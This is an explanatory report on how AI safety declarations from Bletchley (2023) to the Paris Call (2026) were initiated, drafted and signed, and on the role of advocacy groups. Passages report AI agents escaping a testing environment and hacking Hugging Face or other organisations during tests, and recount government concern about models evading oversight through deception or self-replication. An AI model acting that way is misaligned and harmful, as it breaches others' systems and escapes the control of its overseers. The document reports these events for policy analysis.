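# How governments come to sign AI safety declarations, and what advocacy groups contribute

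## What an AI safety declaration is, and the main ones since 2023

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a one-page statement on the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 signatories, who represent 20 states and the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU). Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The signatories want companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They also want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, and members of the United Nations (UN) to explore a new international institution that could set standards and make verification possible. The statement is not legally binding. Hindustan Times, in *World leaders call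 for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), pointed out that the leaders created no agency and set no technical thresholds, so governments would still have to negotiate both.

An AI safety declaration is a public text in which governments state shared views or intentions on the risks of advanced AI. The Call for Control is one example. Governments have issued a series of these declarations since November 2023, when the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They create no obligations under international law, although they may have political or domestic effects. Their titles don't reliably identify them, because some are called declarations and others statements or calls, and a single text can have several names. The Élysée published one text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but it appears on the Prime Minister of Canada's site as *Joint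 declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) and on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch title could be confused with the declaration from a February 2025 summit in Paris, which had different signatories and a different subject.

A signatory is any government, leader or organisation that a declaration lists as a supporter. Officials and journalists use "sign", "endorse" and "join" interchangeably, and often nobody literally signs anything. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) closes with a list of the countries "represented" and a note that New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the meeting. The host is the government that convenes the meeting or launches the text, and it usually drafts the text too. The addressee is the party that a clause asks to act, which may be neither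 the host nor a signatory. For example, the first demand in the Call for Control is addressed to AI companies, none of which signed it.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The governments at Bletchley used roughly this definition, covering models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and also included specialised systems with harmful capabilities. Read literally, "today's" fixes the threshold at November 2023, and many models have passed it since. If the threshold moves with the technology, nobody can say in advance which models a promise will cover. The signatories of the Call for Control left the term "frontier AI" undefined.

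Several declarations rely on AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The UK founded the first at the time of the Bletchley summit, with £100 million of initial funding, and the US, Japan and Singapore had followed by May 2024, according to the British government's press release *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. In *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the network's members described it as a forum for pooling technical expertise from around the world. The British institute and the network have since dropped "safety" from their names, and are now the AI Security Institute and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

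An advocacy group is a non-profit organisation, campaign or expert coalition that tries to change what governments do. Advocacy groups are part of civil society, which covers organisations outside government and business, including unions, charities and think tanks. In November 2026, civil society organisations were among both the signatories and the critics of the Paris Call. The signatories included LawZero, the AI safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as well as SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French think tank Ifri, according to a list from the Canadian prime minister's office reported in *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (A Haber, 2026). The French group CeSIA objected that the text was too weak, as *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported.

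### Treaties, company pledges and petitions

A leader can join a declaration in an afternoon because it needs no ratification, unlike a treaty such as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. A state that signs takes on the obligations only when it ratifies, usually after its parliament has approved. The convention needed five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members, before it could enter into force. The Council's treaty office lists the ratifications, which show whom the convention binds, as well as the longer list of signatures.

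Companies also make their own pledges, separate from the declarations that governments sign. On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, 16 technology companies from the US, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments welcomed. According to the British government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the companies that had not yet published a framework for measuring the risks of their models promised to do so before the next summit. At New Delhi in February 2026, companies again made voluntary commitments alongside the governments' text, this time to study how people use AI and to evaluate it in more languages.

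Six governments signed the Paris Call, so it counts as a declaration, but ten companies signed it too, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The French presidency presented it as the first declaration to gather companies' commitments behind a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Sixteen companies had already signed commitments in Seoul, so the Paris Call was new only in that companies and governments signed the same text.

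Petitions come from outside government and make demands of it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, for example, urges international limits on unacceptable AI risks. Campaigners launched it during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly, and more than 300 prominent figures and over 90 organisations support it. The supporters include 11 former heads of state and ministers, none of whom can speak for a government. A petition may help bring about a declaration, but its signatures do not count as government signatures.

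### The main declarations

The counts below separate states from other bodies. For the two texts of autumn 2026 they are the figures at launch.

| Date | Declaration | Host | Signatories | Main subject | US | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | UK | 28 states and the EU; New Zealand joined later | Severe risks from frontier AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
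| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | South Korea and UK | 10 states and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Yes | No | Yes |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | South Korea and UK | 27 states and the EU | Thresholds for severe risk; innovation and inclusivity | Yes | No | Yes |
| 11 February 2025 | Paris summit declaration | France, with India | 58 or 61 states, by press counts | Open, inclusive and ethical AI | No | Yes | No |
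| 21 February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | India | 86 to 89 states, with one or two organisations | Growth, access and social good | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Finland and Norway | 20 states and the European Commission | Human control, testing and international oversight | No | No | No |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | France | 6 states, 10 companies and several civil society organisations | Evaluation, incident warnings and responsibility | No | No | No |

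The US, China and the UK have all signed the same text only twice, at Bletchley and in New Delhi. The Bletchley text warned of catastrophic harm. The New Delhi text was about growth and access and contained no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah reported in *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). At the Seoul summit, held between the two, China sent a delegation and took part in the ministers' discussions, but it appears on neither list in the Australian Government's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Nine months later in Paris, China signed, while the US and the UK, which had both signed in Seoul, refused. The UK refused because it found the text vague. The US warned against over-regulation when it refused, as ITPro reported in *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*.

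None of the three signed either declaration of autumn 2026. All had some contact with the process or its subject, so attendance does not necessarily mean support. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the leaders of the UK, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the November meeting in Paris, but none of their countries is among the six that signed the Paris Call. Five of the six (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had already backed the Call for Control in September, so France was the only government that the Paris Call added. The more important addition was the companies that signed, though Google and Meta did not.

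Both texts are still open to new signatories, and the Canadian prime minister's office has said that the Paris list will change as others join. Campaigners who want to cite a current total should check the hosts' pages first.

Some international declarations about AI do not belong in the table. In November 2026 the US and nine partners, including the UK, Japan, India and Australia, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, which concerns supply chains. A News reported that the signatories aim to protect the technologies and infrastructure behind advanced AI and to reduce their dependence on too few suppliers. "Secure" in the title refers to access to materials and equipment, and the signatories took no position on whether frontier models are safe.

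### Why the counts differ

Most disagreements over numbers arise because sources count different things, such as leaders or countries. Hindustan Times correctly counted "22 political leaders" for the Call for Control. The Straits Times, in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, also correctly counted Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries. But the same article wrongly called Singapore the only Asian country involved, when Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates are also on the list. The Jakarta Post, in *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), wrote of leaders from "more than 20 countries", which is true only if the Commission counts as a country.

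The 22 names represent 20 countries and the Commission, because Finland appears twice and one name is von der Leyen's. Counting them as 22 countries therefore overstates the number of states by two. A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries together with the Commission. She most likely subtracted von der Leyen but counted Finland twice, though the list was open and an overnight addition would produce the same figure.

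Reported signatory counts vary more for the New Delhi declaration. On the day of the declaration, Daily Sabah reported 86 countries and two international organisations. The figure "88 countries" probably counts those organisations as countries. Three days later, Global Government Forum reported 89 countries and the EU in *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), a difference that counting organisations as countries cannot explain. If both reports were accurate when published, at least three more countries had joined in the meantime.

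Late joining may also explain why counts of signatories differ for the 2025 Paris summit. The Brussels Times, in *Paris Summit* (2025), counted 58 countries, while the Czech outlet Aktuálně.cz, in *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*, counted 61. The Élysée had told Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill of Reuters that more countries might sign in the hours after the event. A count without a date is therefore unreliable, and it is safest to list states and other bodies separately and give the date.

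### From catastrophe to growth, and back to control

At Bletchley, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They singled out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and the possibility that systems would not do what people intended. Six months later, in Seoul, leaders made innovation and inclusivity equal goals with safety. This widened the agenda but did not yet weaken the concern about danger. The next day, ministers described the dangers more specifically than governments had at Bletchley, including models that could help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight through deception or replicate without permission.

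The Paris declaration of February 2025 dropped most of this. In *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of university slides, Knott found nothing concrete in the declaration about AI risks or safety, and no mention of the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley. He also quoted Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, complaining that the drafters had ignored the consensus of 2023. The New Delhi declaration moved further away from safety. India organised it around seven "chakras", including skills, wider access, scientific discovery and economic growth. It still covered security, but mainly in terms of voluntary measures led by industry.

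In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also broken into other organisations during tests. In September a former Anthropic researcher warned publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and within days the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Støre said that he and Stubb launched their initiative in response to concerns from people at AI companies (A News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). The Call for Control opens with AI's potential to improve lives and strengthen economies, then warns of serious risks and refers to the incidents in general terms. In November the signatories of the Paris Call agreed to evaluate models for loss of control as well as for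 misuse in cyberattacks and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons.

Part of the swing back to safety reflects a change in who wrote the declarations and who was willing to sign them, rather than a change of mind among governments as a whole. The early declarations came out of a series of summits where each host had a large say in the subject, and the New Delhi summit was the first in a developing country. The Call for Control came from outside that series, and 20 states signed it, compared with at least 86 for the New Delhi text seven months earlier. The growth agenda also remains in the newer texts. Stubb, Støre and their co-signatories insisted that oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI, and the Paris Call begins with AI that is "useful, and widely available to all" before it mentions any risks.

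## How advocacy groups get a declaration onto the agenda

Before officials draft a declaration, somebody has to persuade a head of government that the subject is worth their time. Campaigners do this by making people who don't follow the technology aware of a risk, giving a leader a reason to act now, and preparing a demand that officials can include in the text. They can achieve one of these without the others. For example, in September 2026 warnings from the AI industry convinced Støre and Stubb that the matter was urgent. The company heads who gave those warnings wanted slower development, but the two leaders asked for testing and oversight.

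Campaigners have mostly relied on four tools. An expert open letter is a short public statement that specialists sign under their own names. A petition also collects names, but the signatories' fame or number matters more than their expertise. In October 2025, for example, Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, backed a ban on research that could lead to AI that outperforms the best human minds, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). In a private briefing, a group advises officials out of public view. A staff letter comes from employees of the AI companies.

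Campaigns rarely publish their budgets, so the costs can only be compared by kind.

| Tool | Main cost | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert open letter | Little money, but years of building trust with the experts | Named specialists share a concern | Whether officials acted because of it |
| Petition | Recruitment and publicity | Support from people who otherwise disagree | Whether the supporters want the same policy |
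| Private briefing | Skilled staff and access to officials, often for months | A link between advice and a particular clause, if officials confirm it | Almost everything, if only the group itself describes it |
| Staff letter | Risk to the signatories' careers, and organisers whom they trust | People who build the technology are worried about it | Whether their employers share the worry or gain from it |

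People who disagree about policy will still sign a letter that asks for very little, but officials will find little in it to use in a draft declaration.

### The 2023 letters and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter on AI. FLI is an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The signatories asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed early, and tens of thousands of people followed. The companies carried on training, and no government imposed a moratorium.

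The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit in San Francisco, took a different approach by publishing a single sentence on 30 May. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Because the sentence proposed no policy, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it alongside Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded by publicly assuring people that his government was looking at the matter very carefully.

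Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after CAIS published its statement. On 26 October, the week before the summit, he quoted the statement in a speech on AI. The quotation is unusually good evidence of an open letter's influence, because it shows that the head of the host government knew the text and found it useful.

This doesn't show that Sunak called the summit because of the CAIS statement. In April his government had already set aside £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models, and on 24 May he had met the heads of the same three companies. ChatGPT had kept AI in the news since the end of 2022. Sunak also said he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation, and a summit would serve that ambition whatever the experts thought. He might well have called one without either letter. More plausibly, the statement allowed a cautious politician to talk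 about extinction by quoting scientists and company heads, without sounding alarmist himself.

Neither letter accounts for what the summit produced, some of which came from private advice. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023), then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, wrote that Carnegie had worked privately with British officials. He said his staff had argued for an international panel of experts, helped to sketch out an AI institute and made the case for testing models before release. All of these ideas appeared at the summit in some form. Governments commissioned a scientific report under Bengio, the UK and the US announced institutes, and some governments and companies agreed to cooperate on testing. Carnegie also attended the closed final session with Sunak, the US vice-president and the company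 heads, which supports the claim that it had access.

But Cuéllar was describing his own organisation's success a week after the event, and others had promoted these ideas too. He also overstated one result by writing that China had signed a joint commitment to test models before release. China signed the Bletchley Declaration but did not join the separate arrangement on testing. Confirmation from the British officials who received Carnegie's advice would be much better evidence than his account.

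### Who set Sunak's agenda?

Critics of the summit thought a small circle had too much access. In September 2023 Politico reported on how Sunak's AI policy was influenced by people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about human extinction. One foundation, Open Philanthropy, supplied much of the movement's money for AI work and also funded CAIS. Critics also looked at the government's own advisers. Ian Hogarth, who ran the AI taskforce, had invested in AI companies, including Anthropic. Matt Clifford, who prepared the summit as one of Sunak's representatives, had co-founded a firm that invests in start-ups.

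On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, protested to Sunak in an open letter. They said he had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI and was focusing on remote dangers while the companies responsible helped shape the rules.

The government replied that it had invited civil society and academics as well as companies, and that it had agreed steps with Hogarth to manage conflicts of interest. Hogarth had disclosed his investments himself in an April 2023 newspaper essay that called for slowing the race to build "God-like AI". An investor who only wanted a return would be unlikely to ask for a slowdown, although strict rules can also protect established companies from new competitors.

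The overlap in funding weakens the campaigners' case. If one foundation pays for several of the groups a prime minister hears from, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. But the overlap alone doesn't show that the funders chose the summit's subject. Hinton's and Bengio's reputations didn't depend on Open Philanthropy, and Sunak had his own political reasons. Critics who say the funders set the agenda are crediting these groups with more influence than the groups themselves can document.

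### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two years later another set of campaigners gave governments a deadline in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Three non-profits organised the call: CeSIA, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. They published it on 22 September 2025, and the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced it in a speech at the start of the UN General Assembly's high-level week. It launched with more than 200 prominent supporters. They included ten Nobel laureates, as well as founders and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025).

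The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to reach an international agreement, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. The agreement would build on existing international frameworks and on promises that companies have already made. The call does not settle what the red lines should be, but its organisers offered examples, such as bans on AI that helps to develop weapons of mass destruction, on mass surveillance and on systems that pass themselves off as human.

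This openness drew criticism from people who share the concern about AI. One critic argued that a red line needs a clear trigger, so that everyone can tell when somebody has crossed it, and that almost none of the examples had one. Governments already use AI for surveillance, and current models arguably give some help with weapons. He could not see how the list differed from any other set of things to regulate, and he feared that supporters had signed with very different policies in mind.

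One of the organisers replied that the call was a first step and that choosing the best red lines would come second. He compared the problem to nuclear power and aviation, where regulators settle on an acceptable yearly chance of catastrophe. He argued that having a number matters more than its exact value, which is arbitrary, and that a technical body could set thresholds for AI and update them as the science changes. He also insisted that the call differs from a general plea for regulation because it asks for international prohibitions, whereas most proposals ask companies to run tests. He partly accepted the concern that supporters might come into conflict later, conceding that negotiating the lines could be painful.

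His reply is reasonable for a treaty, where negotiators can leave the technical detail to an expert body. It is less convincing for a campaign that wanted something from governments in 15 months, because an official who wanted to act on the call in late 2025 had a deadline but no wording to propose. The campaign did well if its aim was publicity. The organiser said it had received some 300 media mentions, which made the effort worthwhile even if no policy followed.

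Governments did little with the demand itself. At the same UN session, the US rejected international oversight of AI (NBC News, *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). Three days after the organisers published their call, the UN introduced the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a body in which all member states can take part. The UN must have prepared it before the call, so the organisers can't claim it as a result. The governments that met in New Delhi five months later did not take up the demand. The Call for Control came closer to it in September 2026 by proposing an institution that could convene states once models cross "capability thresholds", but it included no prohibitions and no date.

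The campaign may have had an indirect effect through Ressa. Støre nominated her for the Nobel Prize when he was a member of parliament. On 1 June 2026, at a conference in Lillehammer, he said he had invited her there after hearing her speak at the UN the previous September. That was very probably the speech that announced the red lines. Støre (2026) recalled in *The global tech companies must take greater responsibility* that he had recently asked her what governments could do about technology that nobody can uninvent, and that she answered, "You must regulate".

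One of the two leaders behind the Call for Control had been in contact with the red lines campaign's most prominent messenger, and admired her. But he took her speech as a warning about facts, truth and trust. When he discussed AI in Lillehammer, he talked about cheap disinformation, the concentration of power in a few companies and feeds that push people apart. He didn't mention models escaping human control, which became the subject of his own declaration less than four months later, so something else must have changed his focus over the summer.

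### The summer of 2026 and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, campaigners had much less persuading to do. Until then they had mostly relied on forecasts and laboratory results to argue that AI systems might get out of control, but now they could cite an attack on a company.

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of leading technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. They wanted governments to be able to slow down research that AI systems increasingly carry out themselves, but they did not ask anyone to slow down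 yet.

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative. The Business Times did not specify how, and their support could have been anything from drafting the statement to handling the press. This is still the clearest documented role advocacy groups played in the events before the Call for Control.

A staff letter usually carries weight because the people who sign it are taking a risk. Many of the 1,100 who signed this one may have taken a risk, but the signers also included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several of the company's co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic replied that its own research pointed to the need for such tools, and OpenAI agreed that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Staff, with outside help, seem to have put into words a position that parts of the industry already held. With this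 much backing from management, it is hard to treat the letter as an employee revolt.

The statement also failed to get its target, the US government, to sign either of the declarations that followed that autumn. If it influenced a declaration, it did so in Norway and Finland, which it had not addressed.

### From a dinner in Rovaniemi to the UN

In the second week of September, Evan Hubinger, a team leader at Anthropic, wrote on X that he personally put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Amodei then published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him.

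Støre gave the company heads' warnings as his reason for acting. He told the news agency NTB that the government would have stepped in if three leaders of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they were making. He found it very striking that the heads of three of the biggest American AI companies were now warning about their own businesses, and he was in close contact with colleagues abroad about a political response. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), which carried the interview on 16 September, also mentions an appeal by more than 1,000 AI workers, almost certainly "Pacing the Frontier". NTB's reporter brought it up as background, and Støre did not refer to it. The reporter also described it as a call to slow development down, which is more than the employees had asked for.

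The idea of a joint declaration came up at a dinner for European leaders in Rovaniemi, in northern Finland, about a week before the launch. The Arctic was on the agenda, but Støre and Stubb agreed to lead an appeal on AI, according to Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026). A week of phone calls to other governments followed. The day before the launch, Støre was on his way to see Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, whose name was on the list when it came out. Støre and Stubb needed about seven days, compared with the almost five months Sunak took to get from his announcement to the Bletchley Declaration. Any group that hadn't already got a proposal to the right people would have struggled to contribute in that time.

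The main Finnish and Norwegian accounts of the launch don't credit anyone with drafting the Call for Control. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites recent warnings from researchers, experts and the heads of the largest American AI companies. In the declaration, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the signatories cite "leading scientists and executives" and the recent incidents. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) also reports the company heads' warnings. None of these accounts mentions an advocacy group, so there is no documented basis for crediting one with the declaration. A group could still have been involved, since leaders have little reason to thank lobbyists in a press release and the calls between their offices were private.

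The declaration's content doesn't help identify its author. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. OpenAI's leaders had suggested a similar agency in May 2023, and many academics and campaigners have too. A group that finds its own proposal in the text therefore can't assume it was the drafters' source.

Stubb's government may not have needed much persuading either. The Finnish foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, is an engineer who coded her first neural network about 20 years ago. According to Verkkouutiset's *Elina Valtonen HS:lle*, she now sees AI as an enormous threat and says the chance that humanity will one day have to fight it is greater than zero. If she already held that view in September, the concern could have come from inside the cabinet. Stubb said at Slush, a technology conference, that he had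 at first been sceptical of the EU's rules on AI but now saw them more favourably, according to ETN's *Stubb uskoo Suomen nousevan tekoälyinfran suurvallaksi*. He also promoted Finland there as a future power in AI infrastructure, with about 150 data centres planned, so he had an economic reason to prefer oversight to a halt.

Both men had another reason to hurry, as the UN's high-level week would bring leaders together in New York and Trump was due to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington that Thursday. According to Enikos, a Greek news site that relayed Stubb's interview with Politico, he hoped the declaration would build momentum and more countries would align with it, and he argued that safeguards were in the interest of the US and China too. He preferred the new institution to be part of the UN, but the leaders left that open so that nobody would reject it merely for being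 a UN body.

The warnings had put AI on the agenda, but the leaders decided for themselves what to ask for, and the resulting appeal was milder than the warnings. As Enikos noted, its signatories did not ask for a slowdown or a pause. They said they wanted to concentrate on managing the risks. Stubb described the options as competing, cooperating or slowing development down, and chose cooperation. Støre was a little closer to the company heads, saying that the most advanced models should develop only at a speed that lets people keep control.

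UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative on the day it launched and urged member states to explore the institution the signatories had proposed, the Emirati state news agency WAM (2026) reported. His support helped the appeal look like more than a Nordic project. Støre had spoken to him a couple of days earlier and already expected him to raise the subject in his speech to the General Assembly, so the support wasn't spontaneous. Guterres also had his own reasons for giving it, since he already counted uncontrolled AI among three existential threats to humanity, and a UN scientific panel was releasing a brief on loss of human control at the same time.

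One advocacy group appears in the press coverage of the launch, as a critic. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs AlgorithmWatch in Berlin, welcomed the wish to prevent harm but said that politicians had misunderstood the problem, because they were losing control of the companies, not of the technology. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate. The EU and the US, he said, could already enforce European law and the laws against hacking, and threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions.

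Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, had no strong answer when the broadcaster NRK asked him what an appeal would change. He said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool available, because a few companies in a few countries held the most advanced research. Urke (2026) reports in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* that by 12 October his government had held a meeting to get advice from experts and others in the field, partly to decide how to follow up the Call for Control. This is the first formal consultation on the initiative described in the Norwegian press, and it took place after the leaders had signed.

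## How the text is drafted, and who has a say in it

Hosts have no shared rules for writing a declaration, but they follow much the same steps before a summit. A small team in the host government writes a first draft and sends it to other governments. Their officials reply with written comments, meet to settle remaining disagreements, and take a final text back to their leaders. The host then collects the names of the countries that will sign. Most advocacy groups see the wording only after that, when nobody can change it.

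### From the first draft to the list of names

The first draft usually matters most, because the host chooses what it covers. A government that wants something the host left out has to argue for adding it and hope nobody else objects.

France's preparations for the Paris summit of February 2025 show how much the host's views can shape the text. A few days before the meeting, the AI policy publication Transformer obtained a draft dated 30 January. According to Transformer's *Leaked*, the draft barely mentioned the risks of AI. Governments had agreed in Seoul to work on thresholds for severe risk and aimed to have proposals ready before Paris, but the draft left thresholds out. Other governments had probably commented by then, so the leak doesn't prove that France's first version was equally thin. But Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science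 fiction", and it seems unlikely that her team pushed for a stronger text.

Officials usually comment by proposing replacement wording. In many negotiations the drafters put disputed phrases in square brackets and then meet, often online, to settle them. Under a "silence procedure", the host sets a deadline and treats any government that hasn't objected by then as having agreed. Drafters also like "agreed language", wording that governments have accepted elsewhere, because it is awkward for a government to object to a phrase it has already signed. Campaigners will therefore generally find it easier to get a sentence from Seoul into a new text than one of their own.

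Most of this correspondence stays private, but the EU leaves a partial record. The Commission endorses declarations on behalf of the Union, after the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, sends the text to national delegations. On 10 February 2026 the Council's secretariat sent a working party of national officials India's "revised" text for the New Delhi summit (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). Three days later it sent delegations the same text for the Commission to endorse, in a second paper (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). In the covering note, this is the second step of the "NBI procedure" (for non-binding instruments). Austria's parliament received the note the same day, under the title *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (Council of the EU, 2026). Both papers carry a marking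 that restricts their distribution, but copies are now online.

An advocacy group with a good contact in an EU ministry or parliament could therefore have learned the wording more than a week before the public did. Reporters at the summit had much less information. TIME wrote that few details were available beyond one sentence in an EU press release.

Countries sign after the wording is settled. India's draft of 10 February left the number of countries blank and ended with placeholder endorsers called A, B and C. On the summit's final Friday, the Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that more than 70 countries had signed and that he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. Journalists were still waiting for the text on Saturday afternoon. The wording had been settled for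 at least eleven days, so India spent the extra day gathering signatories.

*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), a copy of the adopted text published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, lists 89 endorsers: 87 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The reports of "89 countries" probably counted the two organisations as states. If so, one country had joined since the first count of 86, rather than three. The number may have risen again, because CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* refers to more than 90 countries and organisations.

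The embassy's list includes the EU and all 27 of its member states, so the governments that shared the Council's papers account for 28 of the 89 endorsements. They are a large bloc if they agree on an amendment, but they don't appear to have secured one on safety after 10 February.

### Why consensus costs a text its sharpest clauses

A host that wants as many signatories as possible has a strong reason to give way to whoever objects. A government that dislikes a clause can refuse to sign, while those that want the clause will usually sign without it, because the rest of the text still suits them and staying away would look petty. The host will therefore usually lose fewer signatures by deleting a disputed clause than by insisting on it, and over several rounds the clauses that would burden any signatory tend to disappear or become vague. The New Delhi endorsers include the US and China,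 Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel, so any sentence that all six can accept is unlikely to require much of any of them.

The Bletchley Declaration is a counterexample, because the US and China both signed it even though it warned of catastrophic harm. The governments were much more careful about what to do about the danger. They agreed that AI should be safe and that they would develop risk-based policies with transparency and testing, as The Logic reported, while recognising that national approaches might differ. They could agree on a frank description of the problem because it didn't bind any of them to a specific duty. Sunak had also chosen frontier risk as the summit's subject, so a government that didn't want to talk about it had little reason to come.

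Governments may decline to sign even a weak text. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI safety institute, told Transformer that the leaked Paris draft said "effectively nothing except for platitudes". He expected the new US administration to have no interest in signing it, and thought the UK should then consider declining too. Both governments declined, the US over regulation and the UK over the text's vagueness. In *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, Olson found the American refusal baffling, given how little the 799-word statement required, but thought the British reason more sensible.

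Vagueness helps when governments want opposite things and are willing to read the same words differently. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, said that the US totally rejected global governance of AI. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the EU's endorsement as reaffirming its commitment to strengthening global governance of AI. The US and the EU both endorsed the declaration, and neither misrepresented it, because the word "governance" does not appear in it.

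### The New Delhi drafts side by side

Comparing the revised draft of 10 February with the adopted declaration shows how the final round of diplomacy changed the text. These are all the differences in wording, together with the section on safety.

| Passage | Draft of 10 February | Adopted declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | "from (number) countries* and international organizations" | "from countries and international organizations" |
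| Other initiatives | "In complimentarily with" | "In complementarity with" |
| Aim | "we will work to fostering" | "we will work to foster" |
| Spelling and punctuation | "centered"; no comma before "in order to accelerate" | "centred"; comma added |
| Section on "Secure and Trusted AI" | Two paragraphs | The same two paragraphs, word for word |
| Endorsers | A, B and C | 89 names, under a heading that now covers organisations too |

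The drafters did not change the text on safety, so there is no evidence here that the US or another government weakened the declaration at the summit. If anyone weakened the text, they did so before 10 February. The word "revised" means that at least one earlier version existed.

The section that survived intact is mild. In it, the endorsers recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that enable innovation. They also recognise a voluntary platform for sharing tools and good practice. The New Delhi declaration never uses the words "risk" or "safety", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. It also doesn't mention the Bletchley or Seoul summits. The Paris statement a year earlier, which campaigners already thought feeble, had at least praised the work on AI safety at both.

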